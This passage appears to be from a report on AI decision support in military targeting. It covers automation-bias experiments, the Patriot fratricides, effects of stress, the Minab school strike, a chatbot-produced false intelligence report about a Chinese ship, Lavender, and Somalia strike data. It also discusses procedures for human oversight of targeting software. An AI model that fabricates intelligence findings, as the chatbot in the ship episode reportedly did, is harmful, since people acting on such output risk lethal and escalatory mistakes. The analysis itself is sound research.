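The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly, but what the person was carrying made a large difference. In the first set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. With clear video and the other factors averaged out, Dobos and colleagues' estimates imply that cadets were right about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when he had a camera, because they often shot him. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the cadets may have done worse by ignoring the labels.

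With 81 participants, however, the study could have missed an effect as large as a correct label raising the chance of a right decision from 50% to almost 60%. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could watch the person for themselves. Dobos and colleagues suggest that both the warning and people's habit of trusting their own eyes contributed to the result.

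People may also accept a machine's facts while rejecting its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None mentioned following the robot blindly. But people don't always know what has influenced them, so their written reasons are weaker evidence of the robot's influence than changes in their answers.

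This scepticism fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement. It may offer little protection in practice, because targeting software usually gives officers what look like plain facts (a vehicle, a location and a confidence level) rather than moral arguments.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-known wartime case of people relying too much on a machine involves the Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks and identifies objects and can fire missiles at them automatically. Its software did not use machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. In another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that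 Patriots also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives this rate as 18% and calls it unacceptable. The rate was high partly because the system identified aircraft poorly and partly because few of the aircraft and missiles in the air were real targets. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles and its air force stayed on the ground, while coalition aircraft flew constantly.

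The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot system's performance. Its full report is secret, but SpaceNews describes the published summary. The Board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and the batteries couldn't combine their radar data with data from other sensors.

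The Army had known about the weakness. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said the system had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises and tests in the region, and recommended operating the Patriot manually. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

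According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered little about false alarms.

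It is therefore hard to say how much automation bias affected the crew, since they had little evidence besides the machine's classification, and training them to be more sceptical wouldn't have supplied the missing sensor data. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a mixture of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. Kahn and colleagues add that if senior officers write procedures instructing people to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, those officers are at fault.

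Unlike the crew of the USS Vincennes, who misreported accurate data, the Patriot crews needed information from outside their own system.

Manual operation also carries a risk, because a ballistic missile fired from nearby arrives within minutes and a crew that waits for confirmation may be too late to stop it. The Board still judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. A commander could keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles, which fly on a steep and distinctive path, and require a person's confirmation for anything that might be an aircraft. But this wouldn't have protected the Tornado unless the crew could also check whether the object really was a missile.

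### Why the experiments disagree

The studies measured different things, and their participants had different evidence to set against the advice.

| Study | Decision | Evidence apart from the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Own aircraft or an adversary's? | A picture with some features hidden, seen for 7 or 10 seconds | People switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same, in the easier rounds | Enough of the picture to check the answer | Cadets followed 8% of wrong AI advice, the public 18% |
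| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve a strike? | Intelligence about the target, with more detail for some participants | Fewer approvals with AI than with human intelligence |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Enemy or civilian? | Images that were hard to judge | People reversed their answers when a robot disagreed at random |
| Dobos and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire? | Continuous video of the person | Labels had no detectable effect |

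Whether people followed the advice depended largely on what they could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants were uncertain and deferred to a machine, while the Australian cadets watched a person move for up to 20 seconds and paid little attention to labels. People in the nine-country survey also followed advice more often in the harder rounds. Those who had done badly in practice followed it more often too, probably because they could tell that they were guessing.

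What people hear about a system beforehand also affects whether they follow its advice. The Australians knew that their labels might be wrong, and the West Point cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system. A general warning is easy to give, but it can lead people to ignore right and wrong advice alike. It would be more useful to tell an analyst that a detector is right 90% of the time in open desert and 30% in snow, because the analyst would then know when to check.

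The Israeli result supports the common claim that high stakes make people distrust machines, but it could also reflect caution, because rejecting the AI's advice to strike avoided killing civilians by mistake. In the aircraft quiz, neither answer was more cautious. For the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to hit them, caution seemed to mean firing. Researchers could separate caution from distrust by having the AI advise against some strikes. People who distrust AI should then ignore that advice, while people who are merely cautious should follow it.

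Automation bias and algorithm aversion could therefore both occur at different steps of the same targeting process. An analyst looking at a launcher about 14 pixels wide, much like Holbrook's participants, has little evidence to check the machine's label against. A gunner with clear video is more like the Australian cadets and may ignore a label that could have saved someone's life. The commander, who sees an estimate of civilian harm beside the proposed strike, may hesitate like the Israeli participants. But an analyst has usually approved the target before the commander sees it. If it arrives as the analyst's finding, with no sign that software made the identification, the commander's distrust of AI won't guard against a misidentification.

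## Does AI help a commander who is tired, hurried or overloaded?

Most participants in experiments on machine advice were rested and safe. A commander in combat may be neither, and stress can change both how well commanders decide alone and how they respond to the software's advice. A short formula shows how these two effects combine, and a few experiments have measured parts of it in people who were sleepless, hurried or overloaded.

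### How often person and machine are right together

Suppose a decision has two options, such as whether or not a vehicle is a launcher, and the machine recommends one of them. The person can be right by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice, so

share right = *p* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong advice overridden),

where *p* is the machine's accuracy.

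These numbers are invented. A rested user follows 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, overriding the other 60% of wrong advice. A stressed user checks less, following 98% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice, and so overrides only 10% of wrong advice. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the rested user is right 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%) and the stressed user 89.2% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 10%). The table adds a machine that is right 60% of the time and a stressed person who is right 70% of the time without a machine.

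| Invented example | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rested user with the machine | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Stressed user with the machine | 89.2% | 62.8% |
| Machine alone | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Stressed person alone | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Stress lowers the user's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points with the better machine, but by 18 points with the worse one. A stressed user does far better with the better machine than with none, but would do better to switch off the worse one. The machine helps this user only if its accuracy is above about 68%.

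If a detector's score dropped from 90% to 60% in snow, a large benefit would therefore become a loss, even if the user behaved as before. But snow would probably lower the unaided person's score too. If it fell from 70% to 60%, the stressed user would still do slightly better with the machine.

The formula also shows that a stressed user's checks can slightly reduce accuracy when the machine is good and improve it only a little when the machine is bad. In 1,000 decisions with the better machine, the user catches 10 of the 100 errors but rejects 18 of the 900 right answers, which leaves 892 right decisions instead of 900. With the worse machine, the same user catches 40 errors and rejects 12 right answers, a net gain of 28.

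All of this depends on the assumption that stress makes people accept nearly everything. Real people don't always do so, and the type of stress affects whether they do.

### After a night without sleep

Some military users of detection software are already tired when they start using it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes operators who search images of the sea floor for threats. They must first deploy and monitor the data-collecting vehicles on the water, so they may have been awake for many hours when the search begins.

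In a 2011 experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system once by day and once between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. When something broke, an alarm went off and software displayed a diagnosis. For half the students, the software also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Everyone could check the diagnosis by opening gauges and graphs, and the researchers had warned them that the software was good but imperfect.

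The students identified 92% to 96% of the faults correctly without the software and more than 98% with it, and they were as accurate at night as during the day. Those whose software also made the repairs found the faults as quickly at night as when rested.

The software's diagnoses were all correct until late in each student's second session, when it gave a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who saw this error by day accepted it, compared with only one of the 16 who saw it at night. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The sleepy students also checked more throughout, opening 97% of the relevant gauges compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer per fault.

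The invented example assumes the opposite. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to compensate. With the extra care, however, they reported more effort and reacted more slowly to a second task. The researchers add that people may respond this way mainly when they have little else to do. In Berlin, a fault occurred every six or seven minutes, whereas an analyst working at the pace Army leaders hope for with Maven would have 72 seconds per decision.

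Sleep loss also made it harder to work without the software. When the researchers switched it off, the students who had used the more automated version took considerably longer to find faults at night than by day. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a study of simulated air traffic control, notes that people who must take over from automation may fail to step in at all. A headquarters that loses its network at night could face both problems.

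### Thirty seconds to answer

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effect of haste in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, 1,372 people worked on short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a brief explanation.

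In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot, as a baseline. The table compares that baseline with the scores of people who opened the chatbot for at least two puzzles. The last row, calculated from the other three, shows how often the chatbot would have to be right for these users to match the baseline.

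| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Users' right answers when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Users' right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Chatbot accuracy needed to break even | 44% | 35% |

Time pressure made people do worse both with and without the chatbot. Because they did worse unaided, a less accurate chatbot was enough to help them. Under the time limit, a chatbot that was right only half the time would have raised these users' average from 33% unaided to about 42%. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to use the chatbot, and they might have used a more or less accurate one differently.

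Wharton Executive Education's summary of the research (2026) blames the harm on deference to AI, but the same deference produced the gains when the chatbot was right. Whether deferring is a good policy depends on the chatbot's accuracy, which the participants had little means of judging.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). They followed its right advice less often with the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%). These differences are not reliable evidence that haste made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

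Gupta (2026) gives a more alarming account in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article that applies the research to war. He writes that the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it were about three times as high with the limit. That figure comes from a separate analysis that pooled the three experiments, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.03 to 9.88. The analysis also counted an override as a success only if the person then found the right answer.

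| What people did after the chatbot gave a wrong answer | Without the limit (approximate) | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Overrode it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Overrode it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The threefold increase is in the odds of following the chatbot rather than correcting it, which rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Almost all of the increase came from a fall in successful corrections. Hurried people still rejected about a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers, but then usually failed to find the right one. Some may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

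For decisions with more than two options, the last term of the formula therefore needs another factor, the share of overrides that lead to the right answer. An officer who rightly rejects a proposed strike plan may still be unable to produce a better one before the deadline. Holding fire is sometimes a safe alternative, but not for a crew under missile attack.

Using the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, participants with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but participants' confidence didn't reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. A busy commander checks the decisions that feel doubtful, so unwarranted confidence could lead them to skip the ones that most need checking.

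The participants were civilians solving puzzles with little at stake. The wrong advice was unusually persuasive because the researchers chose the mistake most people make on their own. By contrast, a detector's mistakes can be odd enough for a person to notice, such as drawing a box around a palm tree.

### Too many things to watch

Overload is probably the most common stress in a headquarters, and the case for AI is strongest here. People who must watch several screens at once overlook things even when they are well rested. In a 2004 experiment with a military map display, people noticed 79% of changes to the symbols, but only 37% when something else happened at the same moment, such as a window closing.

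*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission that overloaded its operators. Each operator had six seconds to identify each target a drone found, while also rerouting a ground robot around obstacles, answering radio calls and watching a map for units that moved. Some operators had software that recognised the drone's targets for them. With it, they noticed more of the movements on the map, answered more questions about the situation correctly and reported a lower workload than when they did everything themselves.

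The benefits for workload and for noticing movements were larger when the software came on only after an operator had begun to miss changes on the map. A targeting cell could similarly hand routine sorting to software when its staff start to overlook things, and take it back when the pace slows. The cell would need a way to detect these lapses, such as planted test cases like those given to airport screeners.

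The harm done by software's mistakes depends partly on which task the software takes over. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman studied this in 2007 with 18 people in a simulated command post, who had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. Reliable software made their decisions faster. When usually reliable software made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. A staff too busy to check recommendations may therefore be safer with software that only sorts and displays information.

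### When two are better than one

Stress also affects how a person and a machine compare, which matters for what they achieve together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

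People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as most targeting decisions do. For tasks such as writing, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.19, although that could be chance.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was equally accurate on both.

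| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the review task, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The results probably differ because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

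None of the comparisons in the review concerned stress, but they suggest what effect it could have. Suppose an imagery analyst scores 81% when rested and 65% after three bad nights, while the detector stays at 73%. The analyst was in a similar position to the bird experts but is now closer to that of the review readers. The detector would probably raise the tired analyst's score by more than the rested one's, but the analyst would no longer be a dependable check on the detector. An army could therefore see a large benefit in its trials while losing its main protection against the detector's mistakes. This doesn't always happen, since the Berlin students checked more carefully when they were tired.

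Most of the AI in those experiments was older software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. AI agents carried out this review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The second figure also comes only from the minority of results that included a test of the AI alone.

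Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision. In a targeting cell, the software might search the imagery and calculate ranges, while an officer might judge whether the intelligence is current and how the strike would affect people nearby. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

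### Options that never reach the screen

The formula covers only the advice that a person sees. Software that searches and sorts also leaves some options out, and checking the options it shows cannot recover the missing ones. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, describes this problem in *The Triage Trap*. He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander at least sees the other possible targets. A commander in the triage trap sees one target and can only approve or reject it.

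If an AI system shows the right option in only 90% of cases, a commander who chooses only from the options shown can be right at most 90% of the time. A stressed user who chooses correctly in 89.2% of those cases will be right about 80% of the time overall.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which software watched hotel security cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them, in a simple disguise, left by a side exit with his head lowered. The software ranked that camera's video below others where it had more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the recording and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error only because of that warning and because the low-ranked video was still available. This is one incident, told by someone who took part.

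Software that filters information for overloaded people will miss things, but they would often miss more without it. For example, if an analyst had time to look at only 40% of the night's images and found 80% of the launchers in them, the analyst would find 32% of all the launchers. If software searched every image and showed the analyst 70% of the launchers, and the analyst approved nine in ten of those, the total would be 63%. That is nearly twice as many, although the analyst would never see the other 30%. People under pressure also consider few options, as Klein's fire commanders did when they acted on the first plan that seemed likely to work.

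However, a busy analyst and the software miss different things. The analyst skips images partly by chance, and another analyst may look at them. The software will tend to miss the same kind of launcher every night, in every headquarters that uses it, and an enemy who learns which kind can exploit this. A staff could reduce this danger and keep part of the benefit by having someone regularly check some of the images the software rejected. If only a few of the 10,000 images in the example showed launchers, a random sample of 100 would seldom include one, so the checks would have to concentrate on images the software had nearly flagged or on places where the enemy would be likely to hide.

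### Working procedures for people under pressure

Talbert proposes several ways to protect judgement in a fast-moving headquarters. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. Whoever authorises it should say in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and doctrine should require the software to show competing explanations. He accepts that these safeguards take time and staff, that people under pressure will find ways around them, and that some may have to be dropped in missile defence. The proposals are an officer's argument, and he reports no trial of them.

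Having people judge before they see the machine's answer could keep them from being swayed by it, and could also help the staff choose which cases to review and notice a change in accuracy. Suppose an analyst choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 66% of cases, and the shared answer will be right about 95% of the time, so the staff can spend its limited time on the other 34%. If the machine's accuracy drops to 60%, disagreements rise to 46%. Over 200 decisions, that means about 92 disagreements instead of 68, a bigger rise than chance would usually produce. The staff would have a warning within hours that something had changed, without having to learn which answers were right.

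More frequent disagreement wouldn't show whether the machine or the analyst had got worse, since an increasingly exhausted analyst would also disagree with the machine more often. And if the same camouflage deceives both, they may agree on the wrong answer. Making a judgment before seeing the machine's answer also takes time that a crew with a minute to act doesn't have. A staff, however, could do it for one decision in ten and still notice a change within a few days.

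Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the machine's confidence made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI did together. It can help only if the confidence is well calibrated, and that of the Air Force's missile-recognition program was not. Talbert would hide the figure until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, because people tend to stay close to a number they have seen. But an analyst who is short of time may need it earlier, to decide which cases to judge. One compromise would be to order the queue by confidence without displaying the figure.

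Rewards and feedback are better supported by evidence. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether it was right. They overrode 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Both changes improve the human terms of the formula. But participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice, even though they were not under time pressure. Commanders seldom get such prompt feedback in war, so training exercises are the best place to provide it.

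Another measure is to use software only in conditions where it has been tested. How much this helps depends on how well people manage without the software. Suppose the stressed user from the invented example faces new conditions in a quarter of cases, and the machine's accuracy in those cases falls from 90% to 60%.

| Policy | Overall share right |
|---|---|
| Use the machine everywhere | 82.6% |
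| Switch it off in new conditions; the person alone gets 70% right | 84.4% |
| Switch it off in new conditions; the person is out of practice and gets 60% right | 81.9% |

Switching the software off helps only if the person can still do the work without it. The Berlin students found this hardest at night, after using the most automated version. A unit that plans to limit its software therefore has to practise without it, including when its people are tired. It also needs someone to notice that conditions have changed.

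The simplest measure may be to let people sleep in the time that AI saves. In the invented example, replacing a stressed user with a rested one adds 2 points when the machine is good and 18 when it is bad, so rest helps most when the machine is bad. If a tool really does in 15 seconds what took the staff of US Transportation Command four to five hours, some of them could use that time to sleep. But the Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which suggests that commanders may prefer to use the time for more targets.

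## What does the record of recent wars show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. A missile also hit a school. The school strike is the best known of a few wartime mistakes in which AI may have played a part. Most of what the public knows about these mistakes comes from monitoring groups and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Some mistakes that people made without AI are better documented, because the American military investigated them and published its findings.

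### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school building was once inside the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

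Those facts are well established. The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so the explanation of what went wrong comes from unnamed officials. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, writes that satellite images had for years shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

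That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The problem of stale records predates Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The proposed strike passed reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Investigators reportedly found that people at every stage were highly confident the site was military. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one from the team looked at the site.

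American doctrine makes target vetting optional, and it is unclear whether anyone vetted this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Maven's part in the mistake is disputed. The software combined intelligence and ranked targets for the opening attack. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) cites unnamed people who said Central Command also used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification; the command declined to comment. Military Times reports that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who relied on a justification drawn from the same outdated record would not have checked the target independently.

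None of this establishes that AI chose the school, but Bloomberg's sources say some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Former military officials who spoke to the news site Semafor also blamed people.

These accounts are compatible, since the software may have worked as its makers intended while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. If so, the users took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is an error of omission. Even then, the fault may lie less with them than with whoever failed to explain what Maven did not check.

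### Would people alone have caught the mistake?

The signs of a school were visible from above, and a person had noticed them. With a recent picture and enough time, another analyst might well have noticed them too. If the same staff had assessed 100 targets over those days instead of 1,000, they would have had ten times as long for each.

But after the analyst's note, people also had almost seven years to correct the record, most of that time without any rush. A similar error occurred in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, when an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that summer that an officer had tried to locate a Yugoslav arms agency from street addresses and picked the wrong building. Staff then checked the location against databases that still listed the embassy at its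 old address. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. No AI was involved, and this was the only target the CIA proposed in that war, so the number of targets can't explain the error.

Whether a slower process helps depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose a reviewer who looks at a new picture has a 60% chance of noticing the school. Three reviewers who do this independently would all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4³). If the three instead read the same old entry and nobody orders a new picture, they will almost certainly all miss it, however long they take.

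A human-only staff would probably have caught the Minab error if it had taken a fresh look at every site, but not if it had just spent more time reading the database. It might also have avoided the strike because it could prepare fewer targets. If it could prepare only 100, it would have chosen the most important ones, and this building might not have been among them. That would have saved lives without making any individual decision more accurate.

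The quality of the available people matters too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people to do it in 2017.

### What changed after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use, but it still can't correct the main database. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its reviews of planned targets before a strike.

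Some targeting experts have proposed using software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. Software suits this job because it is tedious, and a tired person would do it badly by the thousandth site. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that armies built their oversight around the speed of human decisions and should now redesign it, using AI to strengthen it.

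The benefit can be large even if the warnings are often wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are outdated, and the software flags 16 of them along with 98 up-to-date ones. Staff could remove most of the errors by re-examining 114 sites instead of 1,000. Four outdated records would remain, and staff might trust them more because the software hadn't flagged them. Nobody has published the real figures for Maven's new checks.

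### The Chinese ship

AI may have played a more direct part in an incident that ended without violence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated during the Iran war, that claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship.

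Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the report came about:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
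4. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. According to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, four people described the planned operation to CNN, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

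The third step probably caused much of the damage, because a standard report looks like an analyst's considered finding. An officer who received a chatbot's answer might have asked where it came from. Labeling reports made with AI could help. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. But Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the American government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

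People stopped the operation, which supports keeping them in charge, but they did so very late, and CNN's sources don't explain what prompted them to look again. Boarding a Chinese ship is so obviously dangerous that someone was likely to ask for the evidence, whereas one vehicle on a list of 1,000 targets is much less likely to get a second look. One source told CNN that this was not the only case of AI inventing something in American intelligence work, and several said that pressure for speed was making mistakes more likely.

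Intelligence staffs have made similar mistakes without chatbots. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American officials were confident in their sources, but after the ship had spent weeks at sea, inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such cargo. The 2026 case suggests that one person with a chatbot can now produce a convincing false report very quickly, though it doesn't show that chatbots misidentify cargo more often than analysts do.

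### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has acknowledged using the Gospel, software that recommends targets such as buildings, and said in 2023 that it helped to produce targets quickly. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, that recommends people as targets. His report in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

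By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point, it had marked 37,000 people. Before the army approved its wide use, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% belonged to these groups. Officers then often approved names quickly, mainly checking that the person was a man. One source, quoted by Airwars, said he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and added nothing but "a stamp of approval".

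The Israeli military rejects this description. It said in 2024 that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and officers must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It later told the Washington Post that its AI tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. It published no data that outsiders could use to check either claim.

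A rule requiring careful review doesn't show that hurried officers followed it. Six officers may not know how every unit worked, and the 20-second check may have been one of several.

The reported 10% error rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have had no such link. That is fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's more than two million people, so an overall accuracy figure could still look excellent, as it did for the launcher detector. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

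The figure is also uncertain. With a sample of 300, for example, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 14%. The staff who checked the sample presumably relied on other intelligence, which could be wrong. The rate would have changed whenever the army lowered the score needed to mark someone or widened its definition of a militant.

The figure also doesn't measure how often a strike killed the wrong person, because a correctly identified militant might have left the house or given his phone to a relative. And the figure excludes everyone else in the building. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. If they are right, people made the decision that mattered most for civilians, and more accurate identification would not have changed it.

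One of the officers told the Guardian in 2024 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger probably distort judgement, but no one has published the error rate of Israeli analysts who did the same work without Lavender, before or after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Lavender's reported 10% error rate therefore can't be compared with a human one.

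### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where the United States has long fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, examines American strikes around December 2017, when Maven reportedly arrived at Baledogle airbase. The Intercept published the same study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

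The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

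The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the rise in civilian deaths. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which might come from less accurate targeting, but also from larger weapons or attacks on busier places. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to one in five, but with this few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in four.

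The Trump administration had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017 and loosened the standard for strikes there. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without any AI.

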